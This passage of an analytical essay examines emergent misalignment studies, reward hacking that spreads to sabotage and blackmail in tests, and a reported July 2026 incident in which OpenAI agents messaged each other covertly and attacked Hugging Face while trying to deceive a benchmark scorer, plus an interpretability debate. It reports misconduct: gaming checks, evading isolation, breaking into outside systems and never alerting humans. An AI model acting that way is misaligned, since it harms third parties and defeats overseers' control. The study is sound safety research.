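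This shows that misalignment doesn't require a loss of ability. It is less persuasive as an explanation of the original effect, because answers written to be evil are not very narrow training data. It is also odd that incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment in these models, since Su and colleagues took their advice data from Wang and colleagues, who had found that it made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The size of the models or the strictness of the scoring could easily explain the difference.

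On the character account, fine-tuning changes only which character the model usually plays. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, think that it also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to play 100 people, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o gave an extreme rating (0 or 5) 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

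Insecure training also made the answers less consistent. GPT-4o rated the same statement ten times as the same person, and after insecure training its ratings differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure training and none before either training. The models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so they had not become worse at everything.

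The most interesting result is that most of the insecure-code models, when given no character to play, still rated statements about care and fairness highly. The original models gave these statements low ratings when they played toxic characters, so this is not what we would expect if the insecure-code models had simply switched to the kind of villain that Costa and Vicente tested. But much of the inconsistency also appeared after harmless training on secure code. The evidence from inside the model is weaker still, because in the one model Costa and Vicente examined, the characters became noticeably less distinct only in the final layers.

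*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defends an older suggestion that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs in models with no safety training. Betley and colleagues produced it in a model that had only been pretrained, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

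In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examine the training itself rather than appealing to characters. They found that better performance on the narrow data generally went with more misalignment. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved much better. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn to be harmful in general more efficiently than it can learn to be harmful in only one domain. This resembles the explanation of grokking, in which training favours a mechanism that does the same job with smaller weights.

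Zhang and colleagues also found some support for the idea that a model's earlier behavior returns. Questions that drew harmful answers from a model before any later training tended to draw them from the misaligned model too, but the correlation was only about 0.3. More puzzlingly, training on the most downvoted chemistry answers that people had written on a website made models broadly misaligned, and so did training on the most upvoted ones, though to a lesser degree. The upvoted answers' effect is hard to explain by the idea that training data suggest a bad character to the model, since good chemistry answers don't seem to suggest one.

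These explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone prevents one of the proposed changes:

| Experiment | A bad character takes over | Characters blur | Safety training wears off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on insecure code while keeping the model's role-play answers fixed | still misaligned | mostly aligned | still misaligned |
| Train on insecure code while suppressing the bad-character features | mostly aligned | still misaligned | still misaligned |
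| Train a model that never had safety training | misaligned | misaligned | no effect |

Costa and Vicente propose a version of the first experiment but have not run it. Betley and colleagues cite two studies close to the second, in which suppressing the relevant activity during fine-tuning substantially reduced misalignment. These studies, together with the results for models without safety training, make a change of character the best supported of the three explanations. But the chemistry answers suggest that at least one other process can make a model misaligned.

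### Learning to cheat

In all these experiments except a few by Wang and colleagues, researchers deliberately gave the model bad examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model may discover bad behaviour by itself when it finds a way to get a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model may write a program that exits before the tests run but is still counted as passing them.

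In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to change the training prompt so that it presented cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, but the misconduct did not spread to other behavior.

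Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass, and included hints about how to cheat. Each training run had only 24 updates. They then scored misconduct by averaging ten measures, eight of which came from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two were how often the model tried to stop the introduction of a monitoring system when it had material it could use for blackmail, and how often it framed a human colleague for breaking the law.

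Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. By the end, the cheating models cheated nearly 100% of the time, and their misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs. When the prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had not learned to cheat.

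The change can happen quickly because of how the training method works, not because of the model's character. The method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt cheats successfully, none is better than the others and the model hardly changes. Most of the learning therefore happens while some attempts cheat and others don't. In one set of runs, misalignment stayed flat once the models were cheating every time.

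Other follow-ups are less clear. In a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that Jose and Stastny cite, inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. In Wang and colleagues' study, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. None of its answers to the study's main test questions were misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. So learning to cheat doesn't always change a model's conduct as broadly as training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's, and a test designed to detect one kind of change may miss another.

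Inoculation prompting works much like the teaching control, since in both cases the prompt makes the bad behaviour legitimate. But it might instead appear to work because the model learns to misbehave only when it sees a prompt like the one in training. Tests without that prompt would then make the model look safer than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. To rule this out, testers would also have to test general conduct with the training prompt and variations on it.

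Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before the reinforcement learning began, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards its answers favoured reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models without this preparation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. These were the four highest scores of the nine runs, which would have a 1 in 126 chance of happening if the preparation made no difference.

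A second set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. This time the training worked as intended, and the model reasoned about ethics that way more often after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but can't easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and general misconduct. They tested only one model, with far less text than a developer would use. Still, the second result is good evidence that the spread of misconduct depends on what a model already associates with cheating.

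### Adding up the updates

One could use these results to argue that explaining each step of a training run doesn't explain the whole. Each update makes a certain piece of bad code a little more likely. But the model's conduct seems to change because of what the examples together suggest about the character of whoever wrote them, and a list of each update's effects would leave that out.

A reductionist can reply that the examples suggest a character through the sum of many small effects. Suppose a malicious programmer is twice as likely as an honest one to give a certain flawed answer. That answer doubles the odds that the programmer is malicious, and twenty independent answers like it multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the user asked for flawed code, both programmers are equally likely to supply it, so even 6,000 such answers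 leave the odds unchanged.

Training doesn't literally calculate these odds, but it could do something similar by strengthening one shared feature a little at every step. Suppose each insecure example adds 0.001 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, which start at −7.4:

| Insecure examples | Log-odds | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.4 | 0.06% |
| 1,500 | −5.9 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | −4.4 | 1.2% |
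| 4,500 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 6,000 | −1.4 | 20% |

Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds of a harmful answer, but the first half of the training raises the rate of harmful answers by only one point and the second half by about 19. Adding up the updates explains both the final rate and why nobody noticed the change for so long.

There is some direct evidence for a shared change. Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on its training prompts, then used the main directions of that change to reconstruct the change on unrelated test prompts. The reconstructed and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The adapter that adds multiples of a single vector is further evidence, since nearly all the harm it does must pass through that vector.

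The equal steps in the table can't be right, though. At 0.001 each, the 140 secure examples in 35 updates would lower the rate only from 20% to about 18%, but a similar amount of training almost removed the misalignment. The secure examples probably had larger effects because the model had become unlikely to produce secure code, while many of the insecure examples came after it was already likely to produce flawed code. An example's contribution therefore depends on when it comes, and the sum has to include that interaction.

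Once the interactions are included, the updates do entail the final rate of harmful answers, as the reductionist claims. The original argument works only against a list that describes each update by its effect on code, because that list omits what the updates have in common. It is like explaining why each traveller bought a ticket without noticing that they were all going to the same conference.

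Nobody has yet shown in detail that the effects of individual updates add up to the general change in conduct. Researchers could test this by recording how far each update moves the persona features, adding up the movements, and checking whether the total predicts the rate of harmful answers in new runs with different data or a different order. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that moved most were not the ones with the greatest influence, which gives some reason to doubt that the total would predict this rate.

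Even a successful sum for one run wouldn't explain why the teaching control turned out differently. To explain that, we have to compare the two runs and notice that they differed only in the user's request.

### Does new conduct mean a new goal?

Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and this seems right for the insecure-code models, even though a model that tells people to rob banks may seem to want to harm them. Something has a goal, in the sense that matters here, if it tends to bring about a particular outcome and finds another way when the first one fails. The insecure-code models' harmful answers don't serve any common purpose. The models also give harmful answers more often when a question asks for an answer in the form of code, which a goal of harming people would not obviously explain.

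If the model had a goal and hid it most of the time, that would not explain why 20% of GPT-4o's answers openly claimed that AI should rule over people, though it would explain why the other 80% were acceptable.

The evidence for goals is stronger in the reinforcement-learning experiments. Blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system and framing a colleague to expand one's own influence are both means to an end. But these scenarios supply both the end and the means, so a model playing a villain could behave exactly like one trying to protect itself.

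We could distinguish a goal of self-protection from imitation of a villain by changing the scenario. Suppose the model could also stop the monitoring system honestly, and blackmail would get the model shut down. A model with that goal should choose the honest method, while one that is imitating a villain might still choose blackmail. If the model made the self-protective choice across many different situations, even when it had to give up reward, that would be much better evidence of a goal than any single act of blackmail.

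Training can also change a model's disposition without changing its ordinary conduct. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 harmful answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. The models behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared, and then showed the harmful character. Tests that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the change.

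Asking the model about its views cannot reliably replace such tests. The model trained on 56,000 documents praising reward hacking described its own cheating as more aligned than the original model did, yet it behaved worst after learning to cheat.

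## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

An agent's behavior depends on its training and its surroundings, which may include other agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages during a test of their hacking skills, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to.

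There are two main accounts of the incident, both published on 26 August. OpenAI released a technical report. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote the other: Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked from some 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. (METR and Redwood both published this report, so Redwood's version isn't a third account.)

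### From a test to an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards.

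The agents' main message board began on the evening of 8 July, and by the end of 13 July it held more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack escalated on 11 July. The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs, but don't know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that the attackers were probably its own agents.

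### What the agents wrote about their reasons

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so the investigators could look up why each one joined. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
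| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The agents were interested in the scorer, the software that decides whether an agent has passed, even though they could already produce the right answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint findings, says that they had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent days trying to understand and deceive the scorer, and hoped that data on Hugging Face would help.

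The attack was largely an attempt to get round a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags they had worked out.

This finding changed the usual explanation of the incident. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that about 60% of the 100 agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records of other runs. The two accounts overlap, since the counts in the table show that at least 86 agents gave both reasons, and the investigators say it was often unclear which came first.

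Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Ignorance of the rules therefore doesn't explain the attack. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent's reason for carrying on, "task impossible, peers doing it", was about the test and the group rather than the agent itself.

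### The messages

The group did some things that no member could have done alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never find out how the scorer treated that answer. On the board, agents near the end of their runs volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own results but would let the others learn something about the scorer. This knowledge depended on one agent taking the risk and another still running to learn from the result.

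Some agents on the board acted somewhat like leaders. One sent about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. But it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack, and only a quarter of the 100 joiners mentioned an assignment. News seems to have mattered more than assignments. After an agent reported a breakthrough on the morning of 11 July, the share of agents on the board who were taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

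The group mostly influenced agents towards more hacking, but messages could also restrain an agent. One agent wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to some data, and first asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

### The test and the training

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

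Agents with hopeless tasks had a reason to look for another way to pass, but they may also have kept working longer, which would have given them more time to find the board by chance. OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning and found that those given more were more likely to take part.

OpenAI also reviewed the training and found that agents had begun leaving one another messages during training runs in May, and that reward hacking had sometimes succeeded. In one run that contributed to the internal model, unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent as before, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. OpenAI's curves partly answer the first question.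 They show the habits growing, but not how much less likely the attack would have been without those habits. Wijk and colleagues couldn't check this because training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It is plausible that the attack needed all three, but nobody has tested this by removing one factor at a time and rerunning the rest. In the closest thing to such a test, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software of its commercial products. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, and the largest drop was more than a hundredfold. So the attack also depended on the agents' initial instructions, which OpenAI doesn't list as a cause.

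### Can we believe the agents' reasons?

An agent's written reasoning is better evidence than a person's later account of why they did something, because the agent writes it before acting and then acts on text that includes it. But it can leave out influences. Only 21 of the 100 joiners wrote about helping other agents and 25 about an assignment, though all had been reading a board where more and more agents were joining the attack. Seeing this probably also influenced agents that didn't mention it.

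The usual check would be to change something in an agent's situation, such as the messages it had read, and see whether it still joined. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the internal model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to go through themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They didn't have time to check the classification in the table carefully. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that plainly malicious behaviour was malicious. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

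The agents also faked commands or outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them obvious small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The investigators found no sign that agents had doctored their written reasoning. I would put much less weight on the exact counts than on the broad picture, which is probably right because the agents' interest in the scorer shows up in their messages and in days of work as well as in their stated reasons.

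### Why did 700 join and 500 not?

Although 700 agents attacked and 500 did not, the 500 probably did not all choose to stay out. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined. So at most about 50 of the 500 were among these 533. The report doesn't break down the other 450 or so, but some may have finished before the attack started or arrived after it had died down, and so never faced the choice.

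For agents that did face it, the stated reasons explain little about why some joined and others didn't. One agent wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away, and it did. But many of those that joined had also recognised that they were doing something wrong, so that recognition can't be what separated the two groups. The agents also differed in their tasks, their remaining budgets, the messages they happened to read and the tokens sampled by chance, and nobody has worked out which of these differences mattered.

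### Why Hugging Face?

The choice of target can be traced to 9 July, when the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful and asked the others about getting access. Another agent took up the request and made progress the next day. Until then, the group had mostly worked on other ways of deceiving the scorer. After the breakthrough on 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped that work to join the attack, some because they thought part of the scorer might be hosted on Hugging Face.

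This explains how the group came to attack Hugging Face, but only partly why it attacked that company rather than another. Hugging Face was a sensible place to look, since it hosts data from similar tests, and OpenAI found that agents had already turned to it during training in May. We can't tell from a single episode what would have happened if the first request had gone unanswered. Another agent might have had the same idea a day later, or the group might have stayed with its other projects until its time ran out.

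Many of the agents, like most of Edwards's travellers, were there because others were. A simpler crowd helps show how much can depend on this.

### Granovetter's two crowds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. If r people are rioting now, the number rioting at the next step is

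r′ = the number of people whose threshold is r or less.

Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot ends with a single broken window. The first person breaks it as before, and nobody joins because the two people with threshold 2 are each waiting for a second rioter.

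Everyone in both crowds follows the same rule, and the rule explains every choice. A person with a threshold of 50 riots in the first crowd because at least 50 others are rioting, but not in the second, where only one is. Together, the 100 thresholds and the rule entail the outcome. But studying the person with threshold 50, who is the same in both crowds, wouldn't reveal why only the first crowd rioted, because the difference lies in the distribution of thresholds. A reporter who saw only the results might describe a violent mob and a peaceful crowd with one vandal, and would be wrong about 98 people whose thresholds were the same in both.

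The effect also occurs when the thresholds are less neatly spaced. Granovetter considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about 4 people, but if it is 13, nearly all 100 join. This is a jump like those in AI models, although the crowd's average inclination to riot hasn't changed.

Nobody has shown that this model fits the Hugging Face incident. A cascade of thresholds might produce the rapid rise from 20% to over 90%, but we would expect the same rise if the agents ignored one another's choices and all reacted to the news that the attack had begun to work. The model also assumes that each agent's decision depends on how many others have joined, whereas these agents read detailed messages and may have been influenced more by what the messages said.

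Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so their thresholds might have been much more alike than people's. Similar thresholds wouldn't necessarily make a group safer. If every agent had a threshold of 20, no one else would join a group of 19 attackers, but everyone would join a group of 20.

### Experiments on groups of models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied group behaviour under controlled conditions in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They repeatedly paired language-model agents and had each agent choose a name from a list. Both agents gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds, and none was told it belonged to a larger group. Whole groups still settled on a single name.

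More surprisingly, groups could strongly favour one name even when individual agents had no preference at the start. In a made-up example, 24 agents begin evenly divided between names A and B. When two paired agents say the same name, both keep it. When they say different names, the agent that said A switches 40% of the time and the one that said B switches 45%. The group ends up agreeing on A in about 92% of runs.

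The bias comes from how individual agents react to a mismatch, so asking each agent for its first choice would not reveal it. Testing the agents one at a time would reveal it if the tests included the situations that arise in a group. The possibility of missing it is a reason to be cautious about safety tests of single agents, but the bias is still consistent with a reductive explanation.

That study used Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024 and far less capable than the agents at OpenAI. Agreeing on a name is also harmless, so the experiment did not test whether agents will follow one another into something they recognise as wrong.

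A later study suggests that small changes to the instructions can alter how a group of agents works together. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl had groups of agents play a guessing game without talking to one another and with minimal feedback on the group's performance. Agents with no special instructions coordinated little. When he gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, they took on complementary roles.

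A similar experiment could measure thresholds for joining an attack, which neither of these did. Researchers could put copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in a closed network with a simulated company, give every copy the same news of a breakthrough, and vary only how many other agents appeared to have joined. If that number made no difference, Granovetter's model would not fit these agents.

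## The dispute over understanding models from their parts

In most of the cases so far, the best explanation grouped many small parts into something larger, such as a circuit, a set of attention heads or a distribution of thresholds. Researchers disagree about whether taking models apart is a good way to find such groupings.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a trained network that cause a given behaviour and work out what those parts compute. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, its leading method for this. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to do more interpretability work in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers that May, the AI safety researcher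 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued for doing less of it.

### Weather, brains and networks

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks to the weather, living things and brains. All of these have huge numbers of components with many weak, nonlinear connections between them, and scientists usually study them at a higher level. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that AI researchers should start from patterns of activity across many neurons, not from single neurons or circuits.

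They also say that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, which could mean at least three things:

- The parts and their interactions don't determine what the whole does.
- They do determine it, but deriving it from them takes too long to be useful.
- A higher-level description explains it better, even for someone who could carry out the derivation.

The comparison with the weather supports only the claims that an explanation in terms of parts would be too long and that higher-level explanations are better. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules because tracking them is hopeless and unnecessary, not because the molecules fail to determine whether it will rain tomorrow.

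### Do the parts determine the whole?

The parts of a neural network fully determine its behavior, and nobody in this dispute seems to deny it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that we understand every individual part of a network without understanding the network, but they also hold that its low-level mathematical facts define it entirely. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. A network would be strongly emergent if its parts didn't fully determine its behavior, but Hendrycks and Hiscott give no example of an output that doesn't follow from the weights and the input.

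The physicist Philip Anderson gave this debate a slogan with his article "More Is Different" (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern everything, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns itself inside out billions of times a second, so it favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the laws would suggest. A sugar molecule is too big to do this and stays left-handed or right-handed. A chemist who works with sugar needs to know which hand it has, and can't get that from the laws alone. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to refer to the new variables and rules that a larger system calls for. So Anderson's slogan is about how we should describe large systems, and doesn't support the idea that their parts leave anything undetermined.

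Hendrycks and Hiscott base one argument on evidence from networks themselves, which often behave in much the same way after researchers remove entire layers. They take this to show that we learn much less from components in isolation than from how those components are organised. They are right about components in isolation, as the example of induction heads that could stand in for one another shows. But researchers discovered this by switching the heads off in different combinations, so the argument counts only against explanations that merely list separate parts.

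Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a similar complaint but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They criticize what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, which uses a separate method for each narrow question, such as which input features mattered most for one decision. They think such answers don't add up to an account of how the system works as a whole.

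One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of the picture would pick out the label, but wouldn't explain why the label affected CLIP's answer more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake, and anyone who knows about these neurons could predict similar mistakes.

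Kästner and Crook therefore recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy, provided researchers work as biologists do, combining many methods and testing rival hypotheses. They call the result "holistic", but add in a note that this need not conflict with reductionist methods. The divide-and-conquer researcher has true but separate explanations and hasn't compared them.

### Is the derivation too long?

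A network's output can be derived completely from its operations, but the derivation isn't much help in understanding the model. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* observes that one can walk through every operation of a model, as teachers do in class, without learning whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner likewise think that a full mathematical description of a language model would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

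Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and doubt that an advanced model has a short, useful explanation. Its weights take up terabytes, while people can work comfortably with about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

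This is a good argument that a paragraph can't reproduce everything a model does, but a much weaker argument that a paragraph can't explain how the model does one kind of thing. A page can't hold the contents of a million library books, but it can explain how the catalogue leads a reader to the right shelf. That explanation is short because it leaves out the books, even though the library still needs them.

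Kästner and Crook describe a real example. Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, in four stages:

1. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, they generated an image that excited it as much as possible, and sorted the neurons into families by what they seemed to detect.
2. They traced the connections back from neurons that seemed to detect curves. Early neurons picked out simple edges, and later ones combined these into lines and then into curves.
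3. They considered whether the neurons were only recognising particular curved objects. Artificial curves with different colours and fills produced the same response, so they were not.
4. One of the researchers set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the explanation. It responded to images much as the original did.

The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. This was possible partly because many of its neurons do the same thing at different angles, so one description covers them all. Kästner and Crook give a similar reply to people who think GPT-3 has too many parameters (175 billion) to be explained. They say researchers are looking for patterns, and the same pattern can recur many times.

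The rebuilt circuit is strong evidence that a short explanation can correctly describe 50,000 parameters. But curve detection is only one task in the early layers of an image classifier, so the circuit doesn't show that anyone can give the kind of explanation Kästner and Crook want, which covers the system as a whole.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that short explanations leave out exceptions. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for summaries of what a model *usually* does. An explanation of the mechanism can do better because it sometimes predicts the exceptions. For example, the network that adds by the Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, as the short account of the method implies it should.

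Their comparison of models with people is less convincing. A driver often can't say why he chose one parking space over the next, and they think it ambitious to expect a clear account of an AI's reasoning when we struggle to explain our own. But the driver has to rely on introspection, whereas an interpretability researcher can record every value in the network, change one and run the network again. Geiger and colleagues see this access as a stark difference between neural networks and brains, economies or the weather.

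Anthropic's own researchers provide better evidence for pessimism. Krakauer and colleagues quote them as saying that a model's mechanisms can apparently be described faithfully only by "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in relatively simple contexts. The length objection therefore fails for some small networks and some parts of larger ones, but it may well hold for a whole language model.

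### The record so far

Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". Their evidence is a list of methods that disappointed people:

| Method or project | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most | The maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values |
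| Labelling a neuron in the language model BERT | The neuron's apparent meaning vanished on a different set of sentences |
| Tracing one task in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters | The work took months, and the parts it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests |

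These failures are not all evidence against the same thing. Saliency maps are single-purpose methods of the kind Kästner and Crook also criticise. Detecting harmful requests differs from explaining how a model recognises them, so a sparse autoencoder could be poor at detection and still be useful for research. The BERT and Chinchilla results are more worrying, because in both cases an explanation that fitted the original data fitted new data less well.

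The list also leaves out two of the field's best results, induction heads and the network that adds modulo 113, published in 2022 and 2023. Later in 2025, OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona feature with the help of a sparse autoencoder. "Roughly nonexistent" is too harsh, although most of the clearest successes involve small models or single behaviours.

Amodei's account of the history is much more optimistic. When Anthropic's researchers first examined language models, they found that most neurons responded to many unrelated words and concepts. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. They then used sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons, called features, with clearer meanings. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial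 model. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million is at most 3% of them.

Anthropic then connected the features in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model answered one prompt. The nodes are active features, and the arrows show how strongly one feature affected another or the answer. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

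The same researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph explains a single answer, so this is far less than understanding a quarter of the model. A correct explanation of the answer about Dallas might not apply to a question about France.

In a more practical test, a red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several blue teams had to find out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei treats this as practical experience more than as proof, which seems right, since the result doesn't show how the teams would have done without those tools.

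In 2025, Dario Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems by 2027. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the comparison supports their view, because an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active during a task but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

### When is a higher-level description good enough?

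Krakauer and colleagues have a demanding answer. They think a system has an emergent property only if a smaller set of variables can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. In the language of probability, if M is the higher-level description and m stands for the details, then ideally

P(future | M and m) = P(future | M).

Once we know M, learning m doesn't improve our predictions. Fluid dynamics comes close to this ideal. Economists similarly use prices, interest rates and unemployment to predict recessions, though much less successfully.

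A jump in a score isn't enough to show emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, which requires a simpler description of the system. They give the example of a program that fails until its last control loop is in place and then suddenly works. The sudden success doesn't give us a simpler description of the program. GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition likewise leaves open whether the model shows emergence in this sense.

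The network that adds modulo 113 comes closer, because someone who knows its five waves learns fairly little more from looking at individual neurons. Researchers found this higher-level description by taking the network apart.

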